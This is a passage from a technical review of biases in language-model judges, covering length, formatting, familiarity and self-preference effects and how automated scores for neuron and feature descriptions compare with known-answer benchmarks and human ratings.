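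The newest measurement comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), in which eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. All eight then ranked the answers without being told which model wrote each one. Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher out of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. This is a correlation, and longer medical answers may well be more complete. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others in which long answers kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions, which completeness explains less easily.

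What looks like a preference for length may partly be a preference for answers that seem informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time on a set where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

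### Formatting and familiar wording

Formatting swayed most of Soumik's judges more than length did, even though both versions had the same content. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The gap is wide, though two people are too few to measure it precisely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs kept the bold headings of the Claude summaries they were first trained on, so a judge comparing an NLA's description with a plain label might prefer the NLA's for its layout alone.

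Plain wording can also be more or less familiar to a judge. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured familiarity with perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

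Wataoka and colleagues used pairs of chatbot answers on which people had already voted. They could calculate perplexity for six of their eight original judges, and four of these six chose the lower-perplexity answer more consistently than people did. For most of the judges, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the two answers. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favour their own answers because they favour familiar text, whatever its source.

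GPT-4 had the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer to another model's, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's answer. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so they could not test their explanation on it.

Later work partly supports them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges gave text from their own model family about twice the probability per token that they gave other text. Controlling for this in a regression reduced the estimated advantage of having a judge from the same family by 61%. The researchers warn that this doesn't prove causation, since some third factor could make text both more predictable to the judge and better in its view.

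*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) argues against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. In its first experiment, judges evaluated selections that models had made, so the models' writing styles could not influence the result. Self-preference was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge. This is weak evidence against Wataoka and colleagues, because familiarity would most plausibly act through wording, which the experiment removed.

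A second experiment found that labels naming the author changed the scores of identical items, which familiarity can't explain. Prompts for scoring activation descriptions don't need to name the explainer, so this effect should be easy to avoid.

### Self-preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their summaries with ones written by the other models and by people. Overall, the models favoured their own summaries, and GPT-4 could identify its own 73.5% of the time.

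The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time, and self-preference increased roughly in line with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship between the two, so the training procedure itself probably didn't cause the increase. The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it can't show how much of the preference was undeserved.

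A judge may also choose its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is good. Suppose a model gets a mathematics problem wrong, then has to choose between its own answer and a correct one. If it still can't solve the problem, it may be close to guessing, and will pick its own answer about half the time. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allow for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem:

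$$\text{excess} = P(\text{choose own wrong answer}) - P(\text{choose another model's wrong answer})$$

Both probabilities are for a choice against the same better answer. Some of their results were:

| Judge and task | Chooses own worse answer | Excess (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
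| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, about 10% of the apparent self-preference remained. The remainder tended to be larger in bigger models. The first row is for one of the summarising tasks that Panickssery and colleagues used. On that task, GPT-4 chose its own worse summaries less often than other models' worse summaries. That result covers only 59 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which ones were worse.

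This is good evidence that a judge's ability to recognise its own work explains little of its behaviour. It is less informative about shared errors, because the subtraction removes their effect. If the other model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge may find both wrong answers convincing for the same reason.

Some self-preference is also justified, because a model that writes better answers should score them higher. Chen, Wang and colleagues make this point in *Beyond the Surface* and propose using gold judgments as a proxy for true quality. Ansari and colleagues instead compare how different judges rank the same answer. If the model that wrote an answer ranks it second and the other seven judges rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places.

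By this measure, all eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of their rivals, but its bias was only 0.97 places. It could hardly have been larger, because the other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers second on average.

Noise could explain part of the two Qwen judges' bias towards their own answers. A judge that ranks partly at random moves every answer towards the middle of the list, which raises weak answers, and Qwen's were the weakest. Noise doesn't explain GPT-5.6 Terra's bias. The other judges ranked Terra's answers above the middle, so noise would have moved them down, but Terra ranked them 2.22 places higher than the others did.

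Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the average bias by only 0.09 places, and removing the scoring criteria barely changed it. The average of the other judges may still be wrong about medical quality, and the physicians' review is unfinished.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studies a task closer to detection. Its judges gave yes-or-no verdicts that a program could check, such as whether a text avoided commas or a piece of code passed a test. The researchers measured how often a judge marked failing output as passing, then divided the rate for the judge's own output by the rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

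On instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. On code, eight were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio was about 20. GPT-5 judged about 97% of all the tests correctly, so its large ratio may reflect only a few mistakes.

This result could occur without favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a task when writing code, it may misread the task in the same way when judging that code and approve the bug. Hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this. Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they rated one or checked it against a list.

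### Model families and shared errors

Awuni and colleagues ran the full cross-family comparison that is missing for feature labels. Judges from four families of open models compared answers to 194 prompts from every pair of families, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the average support for each family's answers, where 0.5 means they won as often as they lost.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three |
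|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Every family did better with its own judge than with the others, by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would have been misleading. Because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, that comparison makes Qwen's judge look very biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi's judge look fair.

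The advantage remained when the researchers allowed for human verdicts on a subset of the answers. It may be an underestimate, because judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order changed, and the researchers counted these pairs as ties. But removing the Qwen judge reduced the advantage to 3.7 points, so its size depends considerably on which model families are included. The models were also fairly old.

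Ansari and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer judges, which ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each judge's rankings of its own answers, so it doesn't separate a preference for the family from a preference for the judge's own answers.

A judge's bias towards a model may depend less on a shared developer than on similar behaviour. Awuni and colleagues cite Shashwat Goel and others (2025), who found that judges favour models that behave like them. How often two models agree is a poor measure of this similarity, because two very accurate models agree on most questions by both being right.

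A better measure asks how much more often two models are right or wrong together than their accuracies would predict. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and the corrected agreement is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance would give, and 1 means that the models make errors on exactly the same questions. The following pairs of models are invented, and each answers 100 yes-or-no questions.

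| | Errors by each model | Errors in common | Observed agreement | Corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 20 | 16 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Pair B | 20 | 4 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Pair C | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Pairs A and C have almost the same observed agreement. In pair C, each model could catch all of the other's mistakes, while in pair A they would miss 16 out of 20. For questions with more than two options, a fuller measure would also include whether the models chose the same wrong answer.

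Researchers could apply this measure to an explainer and a scorer by having both do the same detection task with labels written by people. A high value would be a sign that the scorer is likely to overlook the explainer's mistakes.

Shared errors also limit the value of a panel of judges. If each pair of judges has errors with correlation $\rho$, averaging $n$ of them reduces noise only as much as

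$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges would. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.44 are then worth about two. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Judges from different families can also share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models' ratings of other models' behaviour agreed with those models' self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Adding more language-model judges would make such a result look better supported without making it more accurate.

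A judge can also favour a model that learned from text the judge wrote, even if the two come from different developers. This is called preference leakage. Awuni and colleagues cite work on it by Dawei Li and others, and distinguish it from the family effect in their own experiment because it arises in training. A list of developers wouldn't reveal this connection between models.

### What should carry over to activation descriptions

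Nobody has tested most of these effects on activation descriptions, so what follows is inference from how each scoring method works. Direct rating most closely matches the studies above, because anything that biases the judge toward a description raises its score.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation score a description only by the predictions a model makes from it. A more elegant description that leads to the same predictions gets the same score, even if the model would have rated it higher when asked for an opinion. This fits the limited evidence from feature labels, where ordinary paraphrases changed detection and simulation scores little and there was no clear sign that scorers favored their own labels.

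A label's style can still raise its score indirectly by making the judge accept more texts. Suppose a confident, detailed label raises the share of activating texts the judge accepts from 80% to 90%. If the inactive texts closely resemble the activating ones, the judge may also accept more of those, say 40% instead of 30%, and balanced accuracy stays at 0.75. If the inactive texts are random, the judge may accept 2% of them either way, and balanced accuracy rises from 0.89 to 0.94. Style can therefore raise scores somewhat with the usual random inactive texts, an effect that harder ones would remove.

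A shared misunderstanding of a word is more serious, because it makes the judge's predictions more accurate. For example, a feature might fire on "but" and "however", and the explainer might label it "hedging" because its model family uses that word for any contrast between two clauses. A judge from the same family would then look for contrasts and accept all ten activating texts and none of the ten inactive ones, giving the label a balanced accuracy of 1.

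Most people would expect a feature labelled "hedging" to respond to words such as "perhaps" and "might". If those words occur in two of the activating texts and three of the inactive ones, a reader who relies on them gets a balanced accuracy of 0.45. The label would mislead such readers even though it helps the judge predict the feature.

Like other shared priors, a wrong belief about the feature itself is less dangerous in detection than in a direct rating, because in detection the real activations will contradict it. The table gives the expected size of each effect, based on this reasoning.

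| Effect | Direct rating | Detection, fuzzing and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Padding or attractive formatting | Likely, but varies by judge | Small, and only if predictions change |
| Familiar wording | Likely | Small, unless it carries a shared meaning |
| Recognising its own writing | Possible, probably small | Very unlikely |
| The same wrong belief about the feature | Likely | Usually lowers the score |
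| The same unusual meaning for a word | Likely | Likely |

Judges usually rate activation descriptions one at a time, as with the 0-to-3 scale that Templeton and colleagues used. Several of the most striking results on ordinary text come from judges comparing two answers side by side, so the effects on direct ratings may be smaller. However, an NLA's description can be many times longer than a feature label, a much greater difference in length than Soumik tested.

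Reconstruction scores need separate treatment because the reconstructor learns to use the verbalizer's style. The experiments on jointly trained verbalizer-reconstructor pairs measure that effect directly, so studies of judges on ordinary text add little about it.

Studies of judges on ordinary text are more relevant to the language models that grade an NLA's individual claims. Even a grader that checks claims against the text may repeat the verbalizer's misreading, as Pombal and colleagues' judges may have repeated their own misreadings. Claims about what a model intends are harder to check, so a grader may score a specific, well-written invention above a plain but accurate statement. Preference leakage is also possible, since Claude models wrote the warm-start summaries and graded the finished descriptions.

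## Comparison with known answers and with human readers

If an explainer and a scorer make the same mistake, scores from more models like them won't reveal it. Some researchers have therefore checked descriptions against a neuron's activations on newly written text, against functions whose rules they wrote themselves, or against human judgment.

### Turning a description into a claim that can fail

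*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al.) treats the description of a GPT-2 XL neuron as a set of strings and tests whether the neuron fires on exactly those strings. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" covers "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and longer phrases that refer to those years.

They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they built two sets of sentences:

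1. To find predicted firings that don't happen, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description and wrote a sentence around each.
2. To find firings that the description misses, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 decided which of them fit the description.

How a language model reads the description still matters here, but the researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

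Precision averaged 0.64, meaning that the neurons failed to fire on about a third of the sentences that fit their descriptions. Recall averaged 0.50, so half of the sentences on which the neurons fired did not fit the descriptions. The descriptions were still useful, since F1 averaged 0.56 and fell to zero when they were paired with random neurons.

Some of the errors are easy to understand. One neuron's description was "days of the week", but it fired on days only when they followed the word "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron's description was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", but it fired about as strongly on words such as "major" and "enormous". Among 100 descriptions that missed firings, the researchers found at least six in which the neuron fired on opposites of the words described, but most of the missed words had nothing to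 do with the description.

Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences from their test, so it did not penalise vague descriptions in cases where readers would disagree about their meaning. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons contain the phrase "related to". Similar wording in "mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients.

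### How a score of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.56 can both be correct

The simulation score was based on ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Five random excerpts seldom reveal that a description is too broad. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Few excerpts contain "2001", so the description would almost always get a perfect simulation score, although its precision would be 0.5 in a test with equal numbers of both years.

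This example explains low precision but not low recall. Recall was probably low because Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as a firing, while the simulation score is a correlation, which depends most on the strongest activations. If a neuron responded strongly to days of the week and faintly to hundreds of other words, the faint responses would barely lower the simulation score of an explanation that mentioned only days of the week. Recall would probably have been higher if only strong activations had counted.

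The precision figure may also be somewhat low, because GPT-3.5's lists give rare words as much weight as common ones. The list for "small or minor changes", for example, included "paltry" and "insubstantial". If a neuron fired on "small" but not on "paltry", its description would be right more often on ordinary text than in this test.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so the score apparently isn't a reliable way to find the most faithful descriptions among the highest-scoring ones. This doesn't show that simulation scores are worthless in general, because every neuron in the sample scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range would weaken the correlation even for a good measure.

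OpenAI had claimed only that these descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". It also warned that even high-scoring descriptions might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

### Changing the neuron instead of the text

Huang and colleagues also tested whether descriptions predict how neurons affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL should answer "2024". If a neuron represents the year, setting it to the value it has when the prompt says 2000 should change the answer to "2001".

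The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, locations, names, time expressions and plurals, which together cover about 27% of GPT-4's descriptions. Each concept had two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, with 256 pairs of prompts per task. Single neurons had little effect, so the researchers replaced groups of them, chosen in one of three ways:

- by how highly GPT-4's descriptions scored for the concept
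- by how well the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the prompts
- at random

On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones. They did better for numbers, but still much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. Choosing by description missed suitable neurons, at least in the first layer, where the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for about 80% of the effect.

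That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the descriptions to edit a model, but it does not show that the descriptions are wrong about which texts activate a neuron. OpenAI had said that its method describes only how a neuron responds to its input. A neuron that fires on full stops might make the next word start with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and "full stops" would accurately describe when it fires in either case.

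Conversely, Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words to do with reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. Intervention scoring scores a description of such an effect by how much its probability rises when the feature is forced on, so familiar wording alone should help little. A strong enough intervention can make the output almost fixed and therefore trivial to describe, so the researchers compare interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

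Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. This suggests that some features with poor detection or fuzzing scores are easier to describe by their effects than by the texts that activate them. It doesn't show that a single description passed one test and failed the other, because fuzzing graded a description of the activating texts and intervention scoring graded a description of the effects.

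### Functions with known rules

Real neurons have no known correct descriptions to compare against, so Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND*, a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose rules they knew. Of these, 1,000 work on numbers, 1,000 on strings of letters, and 275 imitate parts of a language model. In this last group, 200 respond to one or two topics, such as road transport, and 75 look up facts, such as the capital of a country. Fifty of the fact functions have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in South America.

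A language model runs the function and describes it. An evaluator, also a language model, then reads the description and picks which of three examples fits it. One example comes from the described function and the other two come from other functions of the same type. For a function about road transport, the examples might be "bus", "skiing" and "Athena". Each function has ten such questions, and guessing gives a score of 0.33.

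Schwettmann and colleagues first gave the evaluators true descriptions, for which a perfect evaluator would score 1.

| Evaluator | Strings | Topics | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B, ordinary version | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Vicuna 13B, trained for the task | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The trained Vicuna's scores are probably too high, because its training included true descriptions of the same functions. Vicuna also computes the topic and fact functions, so the same model produces the correct outputs and evaluates the descriptions. GPT-4 had no such connection and did nearly as well.

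The answer key has some errors. Vicuna's topic functions should return values near 1 for related words and near 0 for others, and their averages were 0.85 and 0.08. But the function for hiking averaged only 0.38 on words that people associated with hiking.

### Descriptions that are nearly right

Rejecting a nearly true description is harder than recognising a true one. When Schwettmann and colleagues had GPT-4 compare descriptions directly with the right answer, it judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same function, and "maps countries to capitals" to be very similar to the version with an exception for South America. A judge can therefore miss that a description is too broad even when given the correct answer.

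The three-example questions are more sensitive, but their wrong answers come from randomly chosen functions. If one in twenty of the other functions also concerns transport, only about one question in ten would include a wrong answer that fits "transportation". The evaluator would guess correctly on half of those, so the broad description would score about 0.95.

Leaving out an exception lowers a description's score by at most 0.2, because only two of the ten questions test it. The models almost never found the exceptions, yet functions with exceptions scored slightly higher than functions without them. Schwettmann and colleagues suspect this is because the questions penalize incomplete descriptions only lightly.

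The string functions allow a stricter comparison, because the describing model also wrote code that should reproduce each function. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on the three-example questions, but its code scored 0.23 when the outputs had to match exactly. Some of that gap may come from the difficulty of writing correct code rather than lenient scoring.

These results show that FIND's evaluators accept many broad and incomplete descriptions, but they don't measure how often an evaluator ranks a true description above a broad one. Measuring this would require scoring true, broad, partial and false descriptions of the same function on the same questions.

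Planted functions may also be simpler than learned features. Each topic function in FIND starts from a category with an English name, so it always has a short, accurate description, while a learned feature may not have one. Schwettmann and colleagues therefore regard success on FIND as necessary but not sufficient for automated interpretation.

Atkinson and Feucht discuss two other tests with known answers. In the first, a method called SASC recovered 88% of the phrases behind synthetic functions, each of which measured how close a text was to a chosen phrase. With limited text or heavy noise, it recovered about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht think the results may have been inflated because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases. In the second test, people compared descriptions of synthetic neurons. They clearly preferred descriptions by MAIA, an agent that describes parts of image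 models, to those of an older method, and marginally preferred them to descriptions written by people.

For descriptions of whole activations, the closest equivalents to known answers come from Dingeto's small story models and the models that researchers trained to keep a secret word. Researchers can use these models to check whether a description gets a planted fact right, but the results give little guidance on claims about what an ordinary model intends.

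### What people prefer

Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write and evaluate descriptions of neurons. One concern was that a description might help the simulator through a hidden code while meaning little to a person. According to Atkinson and Feucht, people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, which is evidence against such a code. OpenAI also found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people.

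A preference for the higher-scoring description doesn't show that it is faithful, since both descriptions may be too broad. Leo Gao, a researcher on the project, noticed that the descriptions were too broad. The precision of 0.64 comes from neurons with the highest scores.

Paulo and colleagues compared automatic scores with human ratings of 81 SAE feature descriptions. People read each description beside at least five texts, 700 in total, and rated the match from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (the description explains the activation of the tokens). The rank correlations with the average human rating were:

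| Automatic score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

With 81 descriptions, a correlation of 0.6 has a margin of error of roughly 0.15, so the order of the top three is uncertain, but the gap between fuzzing and the bottom two is probably real.

Fuzzing may agree best with people because both judge labels against particular tokens. If people saw only activating texts, as in Templeton and colleagues' ratings, they also failed to detect labels that were too broad, as fuzzing does. High agreement would then partly mean that both missed the same false positives.

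Zeng and colleagues report even closer agreement for the ratings in ScopeSAE. People and GPT-4o scored 100 features from 1 to 5 with the same instructions. They gave the same score to 91 features, differed by one point on seven, and differed by two points on the other two.

Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most features get high scores. If half of the scores were 5, 45% were 4 and the rest were 3, two raters who assigned them at random would agree about 46% of the time. The 91% agreement is far above that, but it is about how consistent the activating texts look, not about GPT-4o's descriptions of them.

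### What people can predict

In a stricter human test, people make predictions from a description. Schwettmann and colleagues ran this test on 25 topic functions and 25 fact functions. Three online workers answered each of the ten questions per function, as did the trained Vicuna.

| Description given | Human accuracy | Vicuna accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True description, topics | 0.975 | 0.992 |
| GPT-4's description, topics | 0.708 | 0.660 |
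| True description, facts | 0.968 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4's description, facts | 0.700 | 0.715 |

Across functions, human and Vicuna scores for GPT-4's descriptions had rank correlations of 0.90 for topics and 0.89 for facts. This agreement is better evidence than human preferences would be, because a description that only sounds good would not help people choose the right example.

The comparison also gives some evidence about whether models share meanings that people don't. Vicuna was trained for this task on descriptions written by GPT-4, so it could have learned to understand GPT-4's wording in ways that people wouldn't. If so, it should have done better than people with GPT-4's descriptions. It did slightly worse on topics and slightly better on facts, so there is no sign of a large effect. However, these functions represent everyday categories and facts, for which unusual meanings are least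 likely. The questions were also the same lenient ones, so people and Vicuna could agree closely even if both accepted a description that was too broad.

### When human labels are the reference

Human answers also contain errors, which matter most for rare concepts. In their study of crowd-sourced ratings, later titled *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) had nine online workers label each of 300 images for clear concepts such as "lizard". The workers were wrong about 13% of the time.

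Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard. A worker with a 13% error rate would correctly label 87 of them, but would also label 1,287 other images as lizards, so 94% of the "lizard" labels would be wrong. If three workers made independent errors and the majority decided, 83% of the "lizard" labels would still be wrong. A perfectly accurate description could therefore appear to have very low precision.

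Oikarinen and colleagues deal with this by taking into account how rare the concept is. If $\pi$ is the share of images that show it and $\eta$ is the workers' error rate, the odds that an image shows it are

$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\right)^{\text{yes}-\text{no}}$$

where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of votes. With a share of 1% and an error rate of 13%, three "yes" votes give a probability of 75%. Two "yes" votes and one "no" give only 6%, although a majority vote would count the image as a lizard.

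The researchers also propose replacing the fixed 1% with an estimate from SigLIP, the model they use to choose images. The check then depends partly on a model's judgment. Linear Explanations, the type of description that did best in their comparison, has a version that learns from SigLIP's labels, so grading that version with SigLIP's estimates could bring back a shared prior.

The formula also treats disagreement between people as random error. That is reasonable for a label like "lizard", but if three people disagree about whether a text contains "common verbs in informal text", the label may be too vague. Combining their votes into one probability would hide that disagreement.
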